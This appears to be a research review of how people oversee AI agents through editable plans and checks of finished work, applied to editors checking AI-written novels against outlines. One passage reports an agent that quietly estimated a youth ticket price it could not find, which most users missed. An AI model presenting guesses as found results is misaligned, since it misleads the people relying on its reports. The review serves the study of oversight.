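People often edit plans to add preferences. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that browses the web and shows people an editable list of steps before it starts. Seven of the 12 participants edited plans, usually for this reason. Some participants accepted results even though they doubted how the agent had reached them. One noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices on an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway.

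In a separate test, help with planning and execution raised the agent's accuracy from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the helper was a language model that had a human-written solution to each question, and it gave the final answer itself in 18% of cases. The test therefore doesn't measure how well people review plans.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) let people change a plan while the agent carried it out. Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chatbot to work on questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans, and found Cocoa easier to steer than the chatbot but no more useful overall. Some ran the plan one step at a time and corrected a list of papers before the agent used it. A novelist could likewise correct each chapter before the model wrote the next, which would catch some faults that no outline could show.

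Participants spent 34% of the session inspecting results with the planning system, compared with 54% with the chatbot. They may have needed less inspection because they corrected problems earlier, or they may have missed more errors. Feng and colleagues didn't measure how many errors participants found.

### Checking the finished work

Auditing usually happens after the work is done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of auditing, each with 12 people. The first used Magentic-UI and apparently draws on the same sessions as Mozannar and colleagues' study. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people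 noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Reviewing the plan wouldn't have helped, because its step of looking up the ticket prices was sound.

In the second study, people judged finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and what the agent had assumed.

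| Summary | Wrong answers that people rejected | Correct answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the process seemed reasonable. Similarly, an editor may read the chapters less carefully if all twelve entries in an outline make sense. A checklist with entries such as "someone explains the blue thread" might work better because she would know what to look for. The comparison is only suggestive, though, since each summary came with different questions, and people took longest with the checklist.

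The third study put the checklist, links to the evidence and a full record of the agent's actions into one interface. People judged 77% of the answers correctly, compared with 73% when they had the record without the checklist, but with so few people that difference means little. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this, because a tick could be wrong. An outline whose chapters a program marks as "completed" would carry the same risk.

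### Why a novel is different

These tasks differ from reviewing a long text. The original plans in He and colleagues' study had only two to four main steps, and most of the flaws depended on how a particular program worked. An editor knows how stories work, so she may be better at judging an outline than a crowdworker is at judging a plan for an agent. She also has more reason to care about the result than a crowdworker paid a bonus of five pence per good plan.

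A novel can also have dozens of faults, some much more serious than others. A bank transfer either goes through correctly or doesn't, but two editors may disagree about whether a character's change of heart is a fault. A factual report is closer to the agent tasks. Its outline may sensibly include a comparison of ticket prices, but the report may still get one of the prices wrong.

Some of these differences make plans look more promising for long texts. Reading a plan to set three alarms takes about as much effort as checking the alarms, but reading a two-page outline takes far less effort than reading a novel. An editor can also compare chapters 2 and 11 in an outline without remembering everything in between.

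### How well do people find plot holes?

Readers seem to miss mistakes largely because they forget details. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, nine English students judged whether short stories contained a planted contradiction, with three students reading each of 50 stories. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stories in the full set averaged only 731 words, which is shorter than many chapters. The students usually went wrong by overlooking a detail. They rarely misunderstood the story, whereas the models they were compared with might mistake a character's bluff for a contradiction.

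The web novelists in Li and colleagues' test found only 17.1% of the planted contradictions, but they had much longer stories to check and little time. They also had to find individual errors, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, people unsurprisingly struggle to connect details many pages apart.

An outline brings some of those details closer together, but it isn't always easy to check, as Lyu and colleagues' annotators found with outlines of 39 events. Neither the English students nor the web novelists had a plan of the story, so their results show how hard the task is without one, but not how much a plan would help.

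### Which faults can the editor see in the outline?

*Finding Flawed Fictions* lists five common kinds of plot hole: contradictions of established facts, behaviour that doesn't fit a character, factual errors such as anachronisms, impossible events and unresolved storylines. An outline is most likely to show the last two, as long as it includes the events involved. Anachronisms and small contradictions usually come from details the model adds while writing. A famous example of such a contradiction is Watson's war wound, which is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories, and hardly any outline would mention where it was.

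For the necklace mystery, the faults might look like this:

| Situation | Outline alone | Text alone | Outline and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gardener is the thief, but the detective exposes the sister | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| The outline includes the blue thread but no explanation, and the text never explains it | Visible | Visible to a reader who remembers the thread | Visible |
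| The outline has the maid give the thread to the detective, but the model leaves the scene out | Hidden | Visible only if a later scene depends on it | Visible |
| The owner goes to bed at ten, but a guest plays cards with her at eleven | Hidden | Visible | Visible, but the outline doesn't help |
| The sister returns the owner's key in the text, but the outline leaves this out | Looks like a fault | No fault | No fault |

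An outline could help the editor most with the missing scene. Without the outline, she might never know that the maid was supposed to hand over the thread, and might assume that the detective found it himself. People in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study similarly wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find. But the editor gets this benefit only if she compares the outline with the text, because the model can still omit a scene after she approves the outline.

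The card game is the opposite case. The outline may have one entry for the whole evening, with no times. The editor would not find the contradiction by reviewing that entry, because the contradiction comes from two details the model added in the prose.

An outline can also cause false alarms. When models summarised fairy tales for *Finding Flawed Fictions*, an automated checker reported plot holes in at least 45% of the summaries, compared with 31% of the original stories. One summary left out the scene in which a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, so he seemed to chase a prince while still asleep. Someone who checked only that summary would report a plot hole that the story doesn't have.

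### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared the mistakes people found in the same long text with and without its plan. To test this, researchers could plant each kind of fault from the table in several mysteries of perhaps 30,000 words. Some editors would get only the text, while others would also get the outline. Both groups would have the same total time, so that the comparison accounts for the time it takes to read the outline. The researchers would then count the real faults found, the false alarms and the minutes spent.

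They should count faults like the card game separately. The outline might help editors notice missing scenes but make them less alert to contradictions in the prose, and a single total could hide both effects.
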